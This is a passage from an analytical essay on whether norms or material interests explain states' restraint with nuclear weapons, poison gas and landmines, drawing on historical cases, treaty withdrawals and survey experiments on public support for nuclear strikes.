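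A realist will say that the United States did not need nuclear weapons in the 1991 Gulf War because it had overwhelming conventional forces. Tannenwald agrees, but asks why everyone treated nuclear weapons as the last resort in the first place, and argues that the stigma against them had helped push the United States to build conventional alternatives. She may be right, but the Gulf War is still a poor test of whether the norm can override interests, because the United States gave up no advantage by following it.

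But officials talked about nuclear weapons differently than they had during the Korean War. The White House chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said "we just don't do things like that", while an army planner spoke of losing the moral high ground, and with it perhaps the fragile coalition against Iraq. Concern for civilians does not explain why officials ruled out nuclear weapons but accepted conventional bombing. The coalition's bombers wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and the resulting disease and shortages killed large numbers of people. A small nuclear weapon aimed at soldiers in the desert might have killed far fewer civilians.

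### How far the material explanations reach

Tannenwald's case rests more on the pattern across the wars than on any single decision. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each explanation accounts for non-use.

| Explanation | Korea | Vietnam | 1991 Gulf War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of nuclear retaliation | Weak | Weak, though a wider war was a real fear | None from Iraq |
| Little military use | Disputed | Disputed | Strong, given the conventional alternatives |
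| Shortage of bombs or trained troops | Strong under Truman, weaker by 1953 | None | None |
| Fear of precedent | Little evidence | Some | The main material concern |
| Other people's disapproval | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Belief that use is wrong | Some officials, including Truman | McNamara and Rusk, hardly Nixon | Several officials, but at no cost |

No single material explanation fits all three wars well. Realists can reply that none has to, because nuclear weapons may have gone unused for a different material reason in each war. But fear of disapproval was present in all three, and it troubled people as different as Truman, Dulles and Nixon.

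Realists answer that angering allies harms a state's material interests. European governments opposed nuclear use partly because they expected any nuclear war to be fought on their territory, and Asian governments could reasonably wonder whether they would be the next targets. But this doesn't explain why a nuclear weapon would have upset these governments more than a conventional weapon with similar effects, as both Cohen's audience and the State Department officer of 1950 took for granted.

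The realists' best explanation for 1991 is fear of precedent. A country with the strongest conventional forces in the world gains from keeping every war conventional, so it has a selfish reason to avoid setting a precedent for nuclear use. Tannenwald finds this motive increasingly difficult to separate from the taboo, since a single strike sets a precedent only where people already treat nuclear weapons as exceptional. The timing also fits the realist account poorly. Fear of precedent should have mattered most when leaders were setting the first precedents, but records from the Korean War contain little evidence of it. It became prominent only in the 1960s, when American officials began to worry about the spread of nuclear weapons.

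McNamara's advice and Truman's refusal to bomb the dam come closest to refuting the claim that moral conviction played no part in nuclear restraint, but the men involved also had prudent reasons for restraint. I think these cases make that claim hard to defend, but they are too few to show that moral conviction was the main reason for restraint.

### Would people with a taboo make plans?

Eisenhower's council approved a plan for atomic strikes, Ridgway held conditional authority to order an atomic strike, and Kissinger's staff drew up targets. These cases seem to strengthen Paul's objection that states with plans for nuclear use do not treat it as a taboo. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Paul describes the norm as informal, unlike the norms against chemical and biological weapons, which states had written into treaties.

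Tannenwald replies that deterrence requires states to plan for nuclear use, because an enemy will fear a strike only if it believes the other side is ready to launch one. She adds that the president makes the decision, and his views may have little to do with the military's plans. This argument fits Kennedy and Johnson well, since their defense secretary, Robert McNamara, was privately telling them never to carry out the plans for first use. It fits Eisenhower poorly, because he wanted the option himself. Perhaps "tradition" describes the restraint of Eisenhower and Nixon, who resented it or weighed its disadvantages, while "taboo" describes that of McNamara, who said he simply thought nuclear use was wrong.

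The word "use" is also ambiguous. In a review of Tannenwald's book, the political scientist Carol Atkinson argues that nuclear states use their weapons almost continually, much as a man in an alley uses a gun when he opens his coat to show it. The norm Tannenwald describes covers dropping or launching nuclear weapons, but not threatening others with them.

### The norm that failed in 1940

If nuclear restraint is mostly a tradition, it could end quickly, and the earlier norm against bombing cities is an unpleasant precedent. Gibbons and Lieber (2018), in *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?*, ask whether the nuclear norm rests mainly on moral or strategic logic, derive different predictions about its durability from each, and test them against the history of strategic bombing. The distinction matters because an enemy's first breach removes the reason for restraint from people who hold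 back for advantage, but not from those who hold back on principle.

The norm against bombing cities had support before the Second World War but did not hold during it. After the First World War, the draft Hague Rules prohibited air attacks meant to terrorize civilians, and the bombing of towns in Spain and China in the 1930s caused indignation abroad. In September 1939 President Roosevelt appealed to the governments at war to spare civilians. Bunk's *Defeating Death Only With Death* recounts that both sides nevertheless came to treat the people of enemy cities as legitimate targets, and that by October 1940 the British public was evenly split on the morality of bombing German civilians. Heavy losses of British bombers in the first year of the war also pushed Britain towards attacking cities. By 1945 American leaders saw the atomic bomb as one more step in a campaign that had already burned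 down much of urban Japan.

Gibbons and Lieber conclude that the norm against nuclear use is much more fragile than most analysts understand. The comparison with the bombing of civilians in the Second World War should worry realists a little too, because Britain and Germany could both retaliate in kind, and that prospect did not restrain them for long. But no great power had kept to the norm against such bombing through a major war before 1939, whereas several nuclear states have fought and even lost wars without using their nuclear weapons. Bombing also spread gradually from factories to the houses around them, with inaccurate aircraft and night raids blurring each step, and it would be much harder for a country to start using nuclear weapons without noticing that it had crossed a line.

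People also made moral arguments both for and against bombing. Between the wars, some advocates of air power claimed that threatening to destroy cities was the humane choice because it would shorten or prevent wars. Larkin and Goddard, who have also studied that period, see a similar dispute starting over small nuclear weapons.

### What small, accurate weapons would change

Goddard and Larkin's *Nuclear Shibboleths* distinguishes two deterrence mechanisms, cost and credibility, which lead to opposite predictions about precision weapons, as the first section explained. Credibility is further complicated because, if the weapons became accurate enough to destroy an opponent's whole arsenal, a state might strike first to disarm its enemy, and the enemy might strike first to avoid losing its weapons.

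Goddard and Larkin find a similar split among the moral explanations. One is the taboo, the rejection of nuclear weapons as such, however small or accurate. The other is noncombatant immunity, the rule that armies must not target civilians or kill them out of proportion to a military aim. A precise strike on missile silos might satisfy that rule, so anyone who objected to nuclear weapons only because they kill civilians would have less reason to object to such a strike. Cohen's planners behaved as the taboo explanation predicts. Researchers have since used survey experiments to try to separate the two explanations among ordinary citizens, with disputed results.

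Goddard and Larkin mainly object that researchers treat a norm as a fixed rule that either holds or fails. They prefer the idea of norm contestation, in which people live under several norms at once and argue about which applies, sometimes sincerely and sometimes to get their way. In the 1980s, American Catholic bishops condemned nuclear deterrence because it threatened mass slaughter. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter used their objection to argue for more accurate nuclear weapons, which would kill fewer bystanders. Similarly, armed drones made it easier for governments to defend targeted killing despite the norm against assassination, because they could say they were sparing civilians.

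The same could happen to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states supported in 2017. Its campaigners call nuclear weapons indiscriminate and inhumane, so anyone who can show that a new bomb is neither may claim to have met the objection. The accepted line could then move from nuclear versus conventional weapons to precise versus imprecise ones. This is a useful warning but hardly a prediction, since Goddard and Larkin say that either side might win the argument, and an observer could attribute any outcome to contestation. The claim would be easier to test if they said in advance which arguments should persuade which officials.

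### Russian threats since 2022

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin has repeatedly warned that Russia would use nuclear weapons to protect its existence and sovereignty. E-International Relations' *From Hiroshima to Ukraine* (2025) describes these threats as calibrated to keep NATO out of the war and to freeze Russia's territorial gains. Tannenwald's norm does not forbid such threats, and they may even depend on it, because a threat to use an ordinary weapon would not cause the same fear.

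Russia has not carried out its nuclear threats, although Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to reply with. The Russian army lost a good deal of occupied territory in the autumn of 2022. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to destroy or damage long-range bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons, at bases deep inside Russia. Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. On the face of it, this resembles the Vietnam War, in which a nuclear state also took painful losses from an opponent without nuclear weapons.

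But every rival explanation also applies to Russia's restraint in Ukraine. A nuclear strike might have brought NATO into the war. Ukrainian troops were spread along a front of several hundred miles and offered few targets worth a nuclear weapon. Russia also risked losing the support of friendly states such as China, whose leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in November 2022. The war is consistent with the argument in a War on the Rocks article that a taboo almost certainly exists but is unlikely to prevent nuclear use on its own, because such decisions have had more to do with national interest and domestic politics than with morality.

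The agreements around the norm have meanwhile weakened. In March 2025 Goddard thought it unlikely that Washington and Moscow would renew New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, and it expired in February 2026. She also said that the rules of the nuclear order at the end of the Cold War no longer applied. If so, Russia's continued restraint is more impressive than it would have been in 1995, but no easier to explain. Tannenwald could use the minutes of Eisenhower's National Security Council, but no comparable Russian records are open, so for now both realists and those who credit the norm can cite the war in Ukraine as support.

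## Do chemical weapons, landmines and the laws of war show the same pattern?

Nuclear weapons make a poor test of realism partly because there are no recent breaches to compare with the cases of restraint. Governments have broken the norms against poison gas, landmines and killing civilians many times. If realists are right, restraint should fail when victims cannot retaliate and when the weapon becomes useful.

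### Poison gas

The norm against gas is older than modern gas warfare. At The Hague in 1899, before any army had gas shells, governments agreed not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and its officials said the 1899 wording did not cover cylinders. Other armies soon followed, and gas killed or injured about 1.3 million people by the end of the war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its possession. Many members reserved the right to reply in kind, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first.

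In the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union all held large stocks of gas, but none of them used it against the others on any significant scale. Italy, however, attacked Ethiopian soldiers and villagers with mustard gas from December 1935, although both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. Japan used gas repeatedly in China after 1937. Iraq used mustard gas and later nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and its chemical attack on Halabja in March 1988 killed thousands of Kurdish civilians. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed about 1,400 people according to the American government, which blamed Syrian government forces. None of these victims could have retaliated with chemical weapons when the attacks began.

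The best evidence for the first prediction comes from governments that used gas against some groups but rarely or never against others. President Roosevelt warned Japan in 1942 that the United States would retaliate if it went on using gas against China. Japan kept using gas there but hardly used it against American troops. Iraq had gassed Iranians and Kurds but did not gas the American-led coalition in 1991. Nazi Germany held back from using gas on the battlefield while using it to murder more than two million people, nearly all of them Jews, in its extermination camps. Moral revulsion is unlikely to explain why such a government did not use gas on British soldiers.

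Even so, these cases do not show that only retaliation mattered. Most Ethiopian and Chinese soldiers had neither gas nor gas masks, and gas is far more effective against people without protection. The victims who could not retaliate were therefore also the most vulnerable to gas, so either realist prediction could explain the attacks on them.

A list of gas attacks also leaves out wars in which one side could have used gas with little fear of retaliation and didn't. The United States had lethal gas during the Korean and Vietnam wars, and neither North Korea nor North Vietnam had a comparable arsenal, yet American forces used no lethal gas in either war. They did use tear gas and herbicides on a huge scale in Vietnam, and said the ban did not cover them. American planners also considered gas for the attack on Iwo Jima in February 1945. Gas might have saved thousands of American lives there,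 because the Japanese garrison was dug into caves and tunnels. By then Japan had little ability to retaliate, but Roosevelt reportedly refused. He may have been thinking of Germany, which was still fighting and had plenty of gas, or of the Chinese, whom Japan could still attack. Still, counting such cases would make the link between gas attacks and victims who can't retaliate look weaker.

### Why the armies of the Second World War held back

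Deterrence alone does not easily explain why Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities but did not use gas on them, since each could retaliate in kind with either weapon. Something else must have distinguished gas from bombs, and scholars have suggested three possibilities.

Frederic Brown, an American army officer, argued in *Chemical Warfare* (1968) that armies refrained from using gas both because they feared retaliation and because they were not ready to use it. Gas was awkward to transport and store, depended on the weather, and slowed down the army that used it. Most officers disliked it and never made it part of their ordinary planning. Commanders who might have wanted gas therefore seldom had enough of it in the right place, and could not be sure that their own side would fare better in the exchange that followed. The fear of retaliation was also partly mistaken, because Germany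 had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders seem to have believed that the Allies had them too.

Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), put more weight on military culture, an armed service's settled beliefs about how to fight. He compared British and German conduct in submarine warfare, bombing and gas warfare. The submarine rules, which Germany had accepted in 1936, were the most precise of the three. They required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, and they collapsed within months of the outbreak of war. In Legro's account, the German navy saw submarines as a way to destroy trade and the Royal Air Force was committed to strategic bombing, so both pushed to escalate. No powerful service in either country had built its plans around gas. This is a problem both for the view that precise legal rules hold best and for realism,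 since two services facing similar risks could behave differently.

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price asks why armies failed to prepare for gas when they prepared energetically for other horrible ways of fighting. He argues that the Hague ban, the old association of poison with treachery, and the public campaigns of the 1920s had marked gas as a weapon that civilized countries did not use. Because of this stigma, officers who disliked gas had a reason to neglect it, and those who wanted it had to justify themselves. On this view, armies were unprepared partly because of the norm, much as Tannenwald says of the untrained troops in Korea. Price also thinks the link with civilization helps explain why Italy used gas in Ethiopia, since many Europeans did not count Ethiopians among the civilized peoples protected by the norm. A realist would reply that Italy used gas because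 the Ethiopians had none with which to retaliate.

Price's argument explains why leaders did not prepare to use chemical weapons better than it explains what they decided once they had prepared. In June 1940, when a German invasion seemed imminent, the head of the British army, John Dill, proposed using mustard gas on the landing beaches. One of his staff objected that people would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. Winston Churchill favoured the idea, and the air force prepared to carry it out. The Germans never landed, but the British government seems to have been ready to break the norm first, against an enemy who could certainly retaliate, because its survival was at stake.

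In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his planners for a cold-blooded calculation of whether using poison gas would help Britain. He thought it absurd to consider morality in the decision. The planners advised against gas, mainly because it would expose Allied troops and civilians to retaliation for too little gain. Churchill complained that he could not prevail against the parsons and the warriors at the same time. Brown would have expected the warriors' objections, but the parsons were an obstacle too, and nobody knows what Churchill would have done if the parsons alone had opposed him.

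The stigma shows more clearly in how other countries have responded since. By August 2013 the Syrian war had killed about 100,000 people, nearly all of them with bullets, shells and bombs, and the United States had not attacked the government over those deaths. After the sarin attack on Ghouta that month, it threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Government forces later used sarin again, but more often they dropped chlorine, which is much less deadly but easier to deny because it has ordinary industrial uses. They seem to have given up some military effect to reduce the risk of punishment. The threat of American missiles was a material deterrent, as a realist would point out, but the United States made that threat over gas and not over the much greater number of deaths from other weapons.

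This response depended on other governments' interests. Iraq faced almost no consequences for gassing Iranians, because most of the governments that could have punished it preferred an Iraqi victory to an Iranian one.

### Giving up germs

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, even for retaliation. It was the first time a major power had renounced a whole class of weapons it already had, and the United States did so without waiting for the Soviet Union. This sounds like the kind of sacrifice that realism rules out.

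Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was probably not much of a sacrifice. His advisers judged that the weapons were slow and hard to control, and that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him explaining privately, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The advisers also worried that poorer countries might learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The renunciation also answered some of the criticism of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

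The judgement was not unanimous. American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could work over very large areas, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some of the programme. Soviet leaders saw more use for the weapons than Nixon, who had given them up. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded their own programme. This is close to what a realist would predict, because each government acted on its view of how useful the weapons were, although the Soviet government did at least have to hide its programme.

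### Leaving the landmine treaty

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. Its members gave up the mines even against an enemy that uses them, whereas many members of the Geneva Protocol reserved a right to reply in kind. No member left the convention before 2025.

That changed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, issued on 18 March 2025, recommended withdrawing from the treaty to give the four countries' forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland announced two weeks later that it planned to withdraw too. All five governments then gave the required six months' notice.

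| Country | Gave notice | Left | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Deteriorated security |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Deteriorated security in its region |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Regional security since it joined in 2003 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Defence needs and a long border with Russia, which is not a member |
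| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Enemies could exploit its restraint |

*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that more countries have left the treaty than any other humanitarian disarmament treaty. Poland's withdrawal notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), is the frankest. In it, Poland warns that enemies might exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Poland had destroyed its stock of antipersonnel mines after joining in 2012. It now plans to buy almost 15 million, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

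This is good evidence for the second realist prediction. The five countries kept the norm while their borders seemed safe and abandoned it when they expected to need mines. Campaigners dispute that need, and Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines, says in its *Frequently asked questions* that mines have negligible military value against an invader, citing research by the International Committee of the Red Cross. But the realist prediction requires only that governments believe mines are useful.

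The withdrawals are weaker evidence about whether the norm ever disadvantaged its members. The five governments waited more than three years after the invasion before giving notice. By Poland's own reasoning, its restraint during that time was a disadvantage. A realist could answer that the disadvantage was small because the Russian army was busy in Ukraine. Even in 2025, Finland's president, Stubb, said in *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb* that his country faced no immediate military threat.

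The treaty's rules may explain why Finland left anyway. A member's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war, so a government that thinks it may need mines in a future war has to leave beforehand. Ukraine did not leave before its war began. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war, which the treaty does not allow, and it has since made and used antipersonnel mines, including some delivered by drones. The other members rejected the suspension, and Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* lists Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia among the countries that formally objected, but this did not stop Ukraine.

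### The members that stayed

Norway also borders Russia and has kept to the ban. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, told Fouche, a Reuters reporter, in April 2025 that a weaker commitment would reduce the stigma around mines and make it easier for warring factions everywhere to use them. Norway (2025) later told a meeting of the treaty's members that disarmament conventions were not meant only for peacetime. But Eide also said that Norway had a very modern defence system and did not expect to be weaker without mines. Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, whereas Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long. Norway may be acting on principle, but it gives up less by keeping to the ban than Finland would.

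Belarus is an even weaker counterexample because it is Russia's ally and has no reason to mine their shared border. Ivanova (2026) writes that Belarus has never signalled any wish to leave the Mine Ban Treaty and had destroyed all 3.4 million of its antipersonnel mines by April 2017.

Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) recounts that it had for years given its security situation as the reason for staying out. That situation was hardly better in 2026. Lebanon did have material reasons to join, since it has a serious mine problem, says it has never produced mines, and may find it easier to get help with clearance as a member. Still, a government that thought only about keeping its military options open would have waited.

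The treaty has 162 members even after the withdrawals, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States never joined, but for more than two decades it behaved much like a member. Abramson notes that it used the banned mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the remaining geographic limits on using the mines. The long period of American restraint suggests that a norm can influence countries that have not signed the treaty, which makes it hard to measure the norm's effect by comparing members with non-members.

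### Do treaties change states or just sort them?

A larger problem, which Downs and colleagues raised, is that states choose which treaties to join. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas, which all had obvious uses for mines, stayed out of the Ottawa Convention from the start. Finland and Poland were the last two EU members to join it and among the first to leave.

A made-up example shows how misleading it can be to compare signatories with non-signatories. Suppose a treaty requires governments to let people pay freely for imports. Of 100 governments, 50 favour free payments and 50 oppose them. Forty of those in favour sign, as do ten of those opposed. Whether or not they sign, 90 per cent of the governments in favour allow free payments, as do 30 per cent of those opposed. As a result, 78 per cent of signatories allow free payments, compared with 42 per cent of non-signatories.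 The treaty appears to raise the share by 36 percentage points, although it has had no effect.

Political scientists have had this argument about a real rule of the same kind, Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. In a 2000 study of more than a hundred IMF members over about three decades, Beth Simmons found that those that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to impose restrictions, even after she allowed for their economic circumstances. She concluded that the legal commitment kept them from doing so.

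Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that the commitment mostly identified governments that would have behaved well anyway. The IMF encouraged countries to accept Article VIII when they were ready to comply, so the countries that accepted it differed from the others in ways that economic statistics might miss, such as political will. She used a statistical model meant to account for these unobserved differences as well as the observed ones, and most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared.

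Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection was a real problem but disputed von Stein's result. They pointed out that a treaty can both screen and constrain, because governments already inclined to comply may comply more reliably after they have promised to. They also objected that her model depended on strong assumptions about the distribution of unobserved factors. When they instead compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, they still found an effect. But this method can match countries only on factors that researchers have measured, so it doesn't address von Stein's concern about unmeasured ones. Neither side could settle the matter with the data they had, and Simmons later described the available corrections for selection as "highly imperfect".

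### Civilians and prisoners

A state can gain much more by breaking the laws of war than by breaking a restriction on payments. Valentino, Huth and Croco, in *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), examined every interstate war from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians than countries that hadn't. This was true even of democracies, and of wars in which both sides had signed. Strategy explained the killing better. States killed more civilians in wars of attrition, in fights against guerrillas and when they wanted to conquer territory.

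Selection makes this result stronger evidence against the law's effectiveness than it first appears. If better-behaved governments are the ones that sign, signatories should have killed fewer civilians even if the treaties had no effect, but they did not. However, a country that has not signed may still follow the norm, as the United States did with landmines, and this would narrow the gap between the groups. Also, for the first half of the century the treaties gave civilians little protection from blockade or bombing, so signatories had promised little, and the agreements were what Downs and colleagues call shallow.

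Morrow looked at more kinds of conduct in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and reached a more favourable conclusion. He scored each side in the interstate wars of the twentieth century on nine issues, including gas, bombing, and the treatment of prisoners and civilians. Democracies were more likely to comply with the relevant treaty if they had ratified it, but ratification made no difference for other governments. When both sides had ratified, each was more likely to match the other's restraint or violations.

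Morrow also found that compliance was worse on issues where individual soldiers had more scope to break the rules. For example, a soldier can shoot a prisoner on his own but can't start a gas war that way. Treaties did comparatively badly at protecting civilians, the issue Valentino and colleagues studied. Morrow's average included easier issues, which explains part of their disagreement. In his later book, *Order within Anarchy*, Morrow adds that violations tend to come early in a war, which suggests that some governments never meant to comply.

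Morrow's own explanation includes selection, because he says that a democracy's ratification signals its intent to comply, and the signal is useful because states unwilling to comply don't send it. His finding about democracies therefore does not show that ratification changed what they wanted to do. His finding about pairs of states is harder for a realist to dismiss, since each side can learn from a shared treaty what the other will treat as a violation. But two states that have both ratified may also be alike in other ways. Germany and Britain had both ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, and Germany treated most of its British prisoners tolerably. The Soviet Union had not ratified it, and about 3.3 million of the 5.7 million Soviet soldiers whom Germany captured died. Nazi racial ideology explains that difference much better than the lack of Soviet ratification does. The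 ideology also overrode reciprocity, since the Soviet Union held German prisoners too.

Realists can explain most of what reciprocity achieves, since holding back so that the enemy will hold back is ordinary self-interest, but they cannot explain all of it. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* describes soldiers who treat prisoners humanely because "that's what makes us different", and calls this a reciprocity of identity, in which people act lawfully so that others will see them as lawful. This is a very loose use of "reciprocity", because an army that treats prisoners well for this reason might continue after the enemy stopped.

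### The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT, seems to have the best record. Almost every country belongs to it, and members other than the five recognized nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But India, Israel and Pakistan, which did build them, never joined. We would expect this record if the treaty worked, but also if it merely separated the countries that wanted nuclear weapons from those that didn't.

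In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate these possibilities using a method Lupu had developed for human rights treaties. *Guest Post by Yon Lupu* describes the method, which first estimates how likely each country is to join treaties. Researchers can then compare countries that joined with countries that were about equally likely to join but didn't. Fuhrmann and Lupu applied this method to the decades after the NPT opened for signature in 1968 and found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after allowing for selection. They suggested that inspections discourage cheating, which realists can accept, and that domestic politics also helps keep governments to their commitment.

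Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is probably the best statistical evidence that an arms control treaty has restrained states, but it depends on how well a country's record on other treaties reflects its attitude to the NPT. A government could willingly sign conventions on torture or trade but stay out of the NPT because it secretly wanted a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu also listed 13 quantitative studies of the treaty, whose results varied a good deal, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines whether statistics can answer the question at all. Later data will not help much, because there are hardly any non-members left for comparison. Only India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Sudan are outside the treaty, and all of them except South Sudan have nuclear weapons.

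## Does support for restraint survive when breaking it brings a gain?

Researchers can't randomly assign countries to treaties, but they can randomly assign people to read different versions of a story about a crisis. The versions differ only in how much a nuclear strike would achieve, so if support for the strike rises with the gain, the gain is almost certainly the reason. The researchers also set the payoff from breaking the norm in advance, which avoids the circular reasoning that is a problem in historical cases.

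Experiments cannot remove the norm, however, because everyone who takes part has grown up in a world where nuclear weapons are treated as special. The best substitute is to compare a nuclear weapon with a conventional one that would be as effective and kill as many people. Any extra reluctance to use the nuclear weapon roughly measures the norm's force, although it may also reflect worries about fallout or precedent.

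### The laboratory in Syria

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this in *Atomic Aversion*. They gave Americans a mock news report in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria, and the United States had to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on the laboratory. Both strikes would kill about the same number of Syrian civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, but the conventional strike's chance varied between versions of the report.

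| Chance that the conventional strike works | Chance that the nuclear strike works | Share preferring the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | About 19% |
| 70% | 90% | About 39% |
| 45% | 90% | About 51% |

Press and colleagues concluded that the American public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, and that people decide whether to support their use mainly by how militarily useful they would be. This is what realists would predict.

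But the same results are also some evidence for the norm. People with no special feelings about nuclear weapons would have no reason to prefer either strike in the first version, so we would expect them to split about evenly, but four in five chose the conventional strike. In the last version almost half still chose it, although it was more likely to fail than to succeed and failure could leave al-Qaeda with a bomb. The experiment is evidence against a taboo that everyone treats as absolute, but it is consistent with a norm that many people would keep even at a higher risk of failure.

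The reasons people gave support the realist objection more. Those who opposed the nuclear strike did so mainly because they feared it would set a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Tannenwald would reply, as she did about the Gulf War, that this fear depends partly on the taboo. Still, someone who opposes a strike for this reason is weighing consequences, and might support it if they thought no other state would copy it.

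People who prefer restraint will not necessarily punish a leader who abandons it. Press and colleagues asked respondents whether they would approve if the United States went ahead with the nuclear strike. In the last version, about three-quarters said they would, including many who would have chosen the conventional strike themselves. A president could conclude from these results that public opposition before a strike need not lead to political trouble afterward.

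### Hiroshima in Iran

Polls about the atomic bombing of Japan seem to show the norm getting stronger, but people who disapprove of Hiroshima seventy years later give up nothing by doing so. War on the Rocks reports that in 1945, 53.5 per cent of Americans supported dropping both bombs, another 22.7 per cent wished that Truman had quickly used many more before Japan could surrender, and 4.5 per cent opposed using any. By 2015, support for dropping both bombs had fallen to 28.5 per cent and opposition to using any had risen to 14.4 per cent, while 31.6 per cent would have preferred a demonstration.

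Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino moved Truman's dilemma to the present in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their scenario, Iran attacks the United States, which is winning the resulting ground war but expects to lose another 20,000 soldiers. The president could instead drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. According to The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan told an audience that 60 per cent of the public supported the bombing when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and almost 60 per cent when it would kill two million.

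Some respondents read a version in which conventional bombing would kill the same 100,000 civilians. About two-thirds of them preferred that attack to the ground war, while a little over half of those offered the nuclear attack preferred it. The difference of roughly 12 percentage points reflects reluctance specific to nuclear weapons. It is real but small, and the rule against targeting civilians evidently didn't restrain most of these respondents much either.

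*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) used the same story but varied the gain over a much wider range. The study surveyed 2,957 American adults in the autumn of 2024. Depending on the version, the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 Americans, or the story mentioned only political tension and public opposition to the war. A nuclear strike would end the war without further American deaths but kill either 100,000 or two million Iranian civilians.

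When the story did not mention American deaths, 13.8 per cent preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 people. More than 20 per cent preferred it when 100 soldiers were at risk, and 50 per cent did when 40,000 were at risk. Support for the strike that would kill two million rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. Different people answered each version, but the figures for the smaller strike suggest that about a seventh of this sample would support it with no American lives at stake. About another third would support it if it saved enough soldiers, and half would not support it even to save 40,000.

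The last group may include people without a taboo, because the ground war killed fewer people than the bomb in every version. Someone who only counted lives, and had no view about nuclear weapons, would have chosen it every time. Some respondents gave reasons that fit a taboo, such as an evil beyond imagination, while others objected to killing civilians or feared that other countries would follow. Slovic and colleagues recruited paid volunteers online, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so the finding that support rose with the gain is more reliable than the exact levels of support.

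One of their results fits neither side very well. After respondents had answered, Slovic and colleagues told them that the military was now considering two targets in the city, one where a strike would kill 100,000 people and another where it would kill two million. Among those who had at first considered only the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent. Some increase is reasonable, because the smaller strike was less terrible. But 40 per cent was well above the 31.6 per cent who had chosen the smaller strike when it was the only option. One respondent described choosing the smaller strike as "kind of like a bargain".

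Slovic and colleagues also asked about eight punitive attitudes, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Respondents who held at least five of them were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who held none or one. About 65 per cent of those who supported a strike considered their choice virtuous, compared with about 70 per cent of those who chose the ground war both times. A realist is therefore wrong to assume that people who favour nuclear use have put morality aside, and a constructivist can't assume that moral conviction favours restraint.

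### Allies, enemies and reminders of the law

Sagan and Valentino worked with Janina Dill to run similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. They found much the same pattern in all four countries, so it doesn't seem to be unique to Americans. But all four have or probably have nuclear weapons, so the comparison doesn't cover the many countries that rely on the norm for protection.

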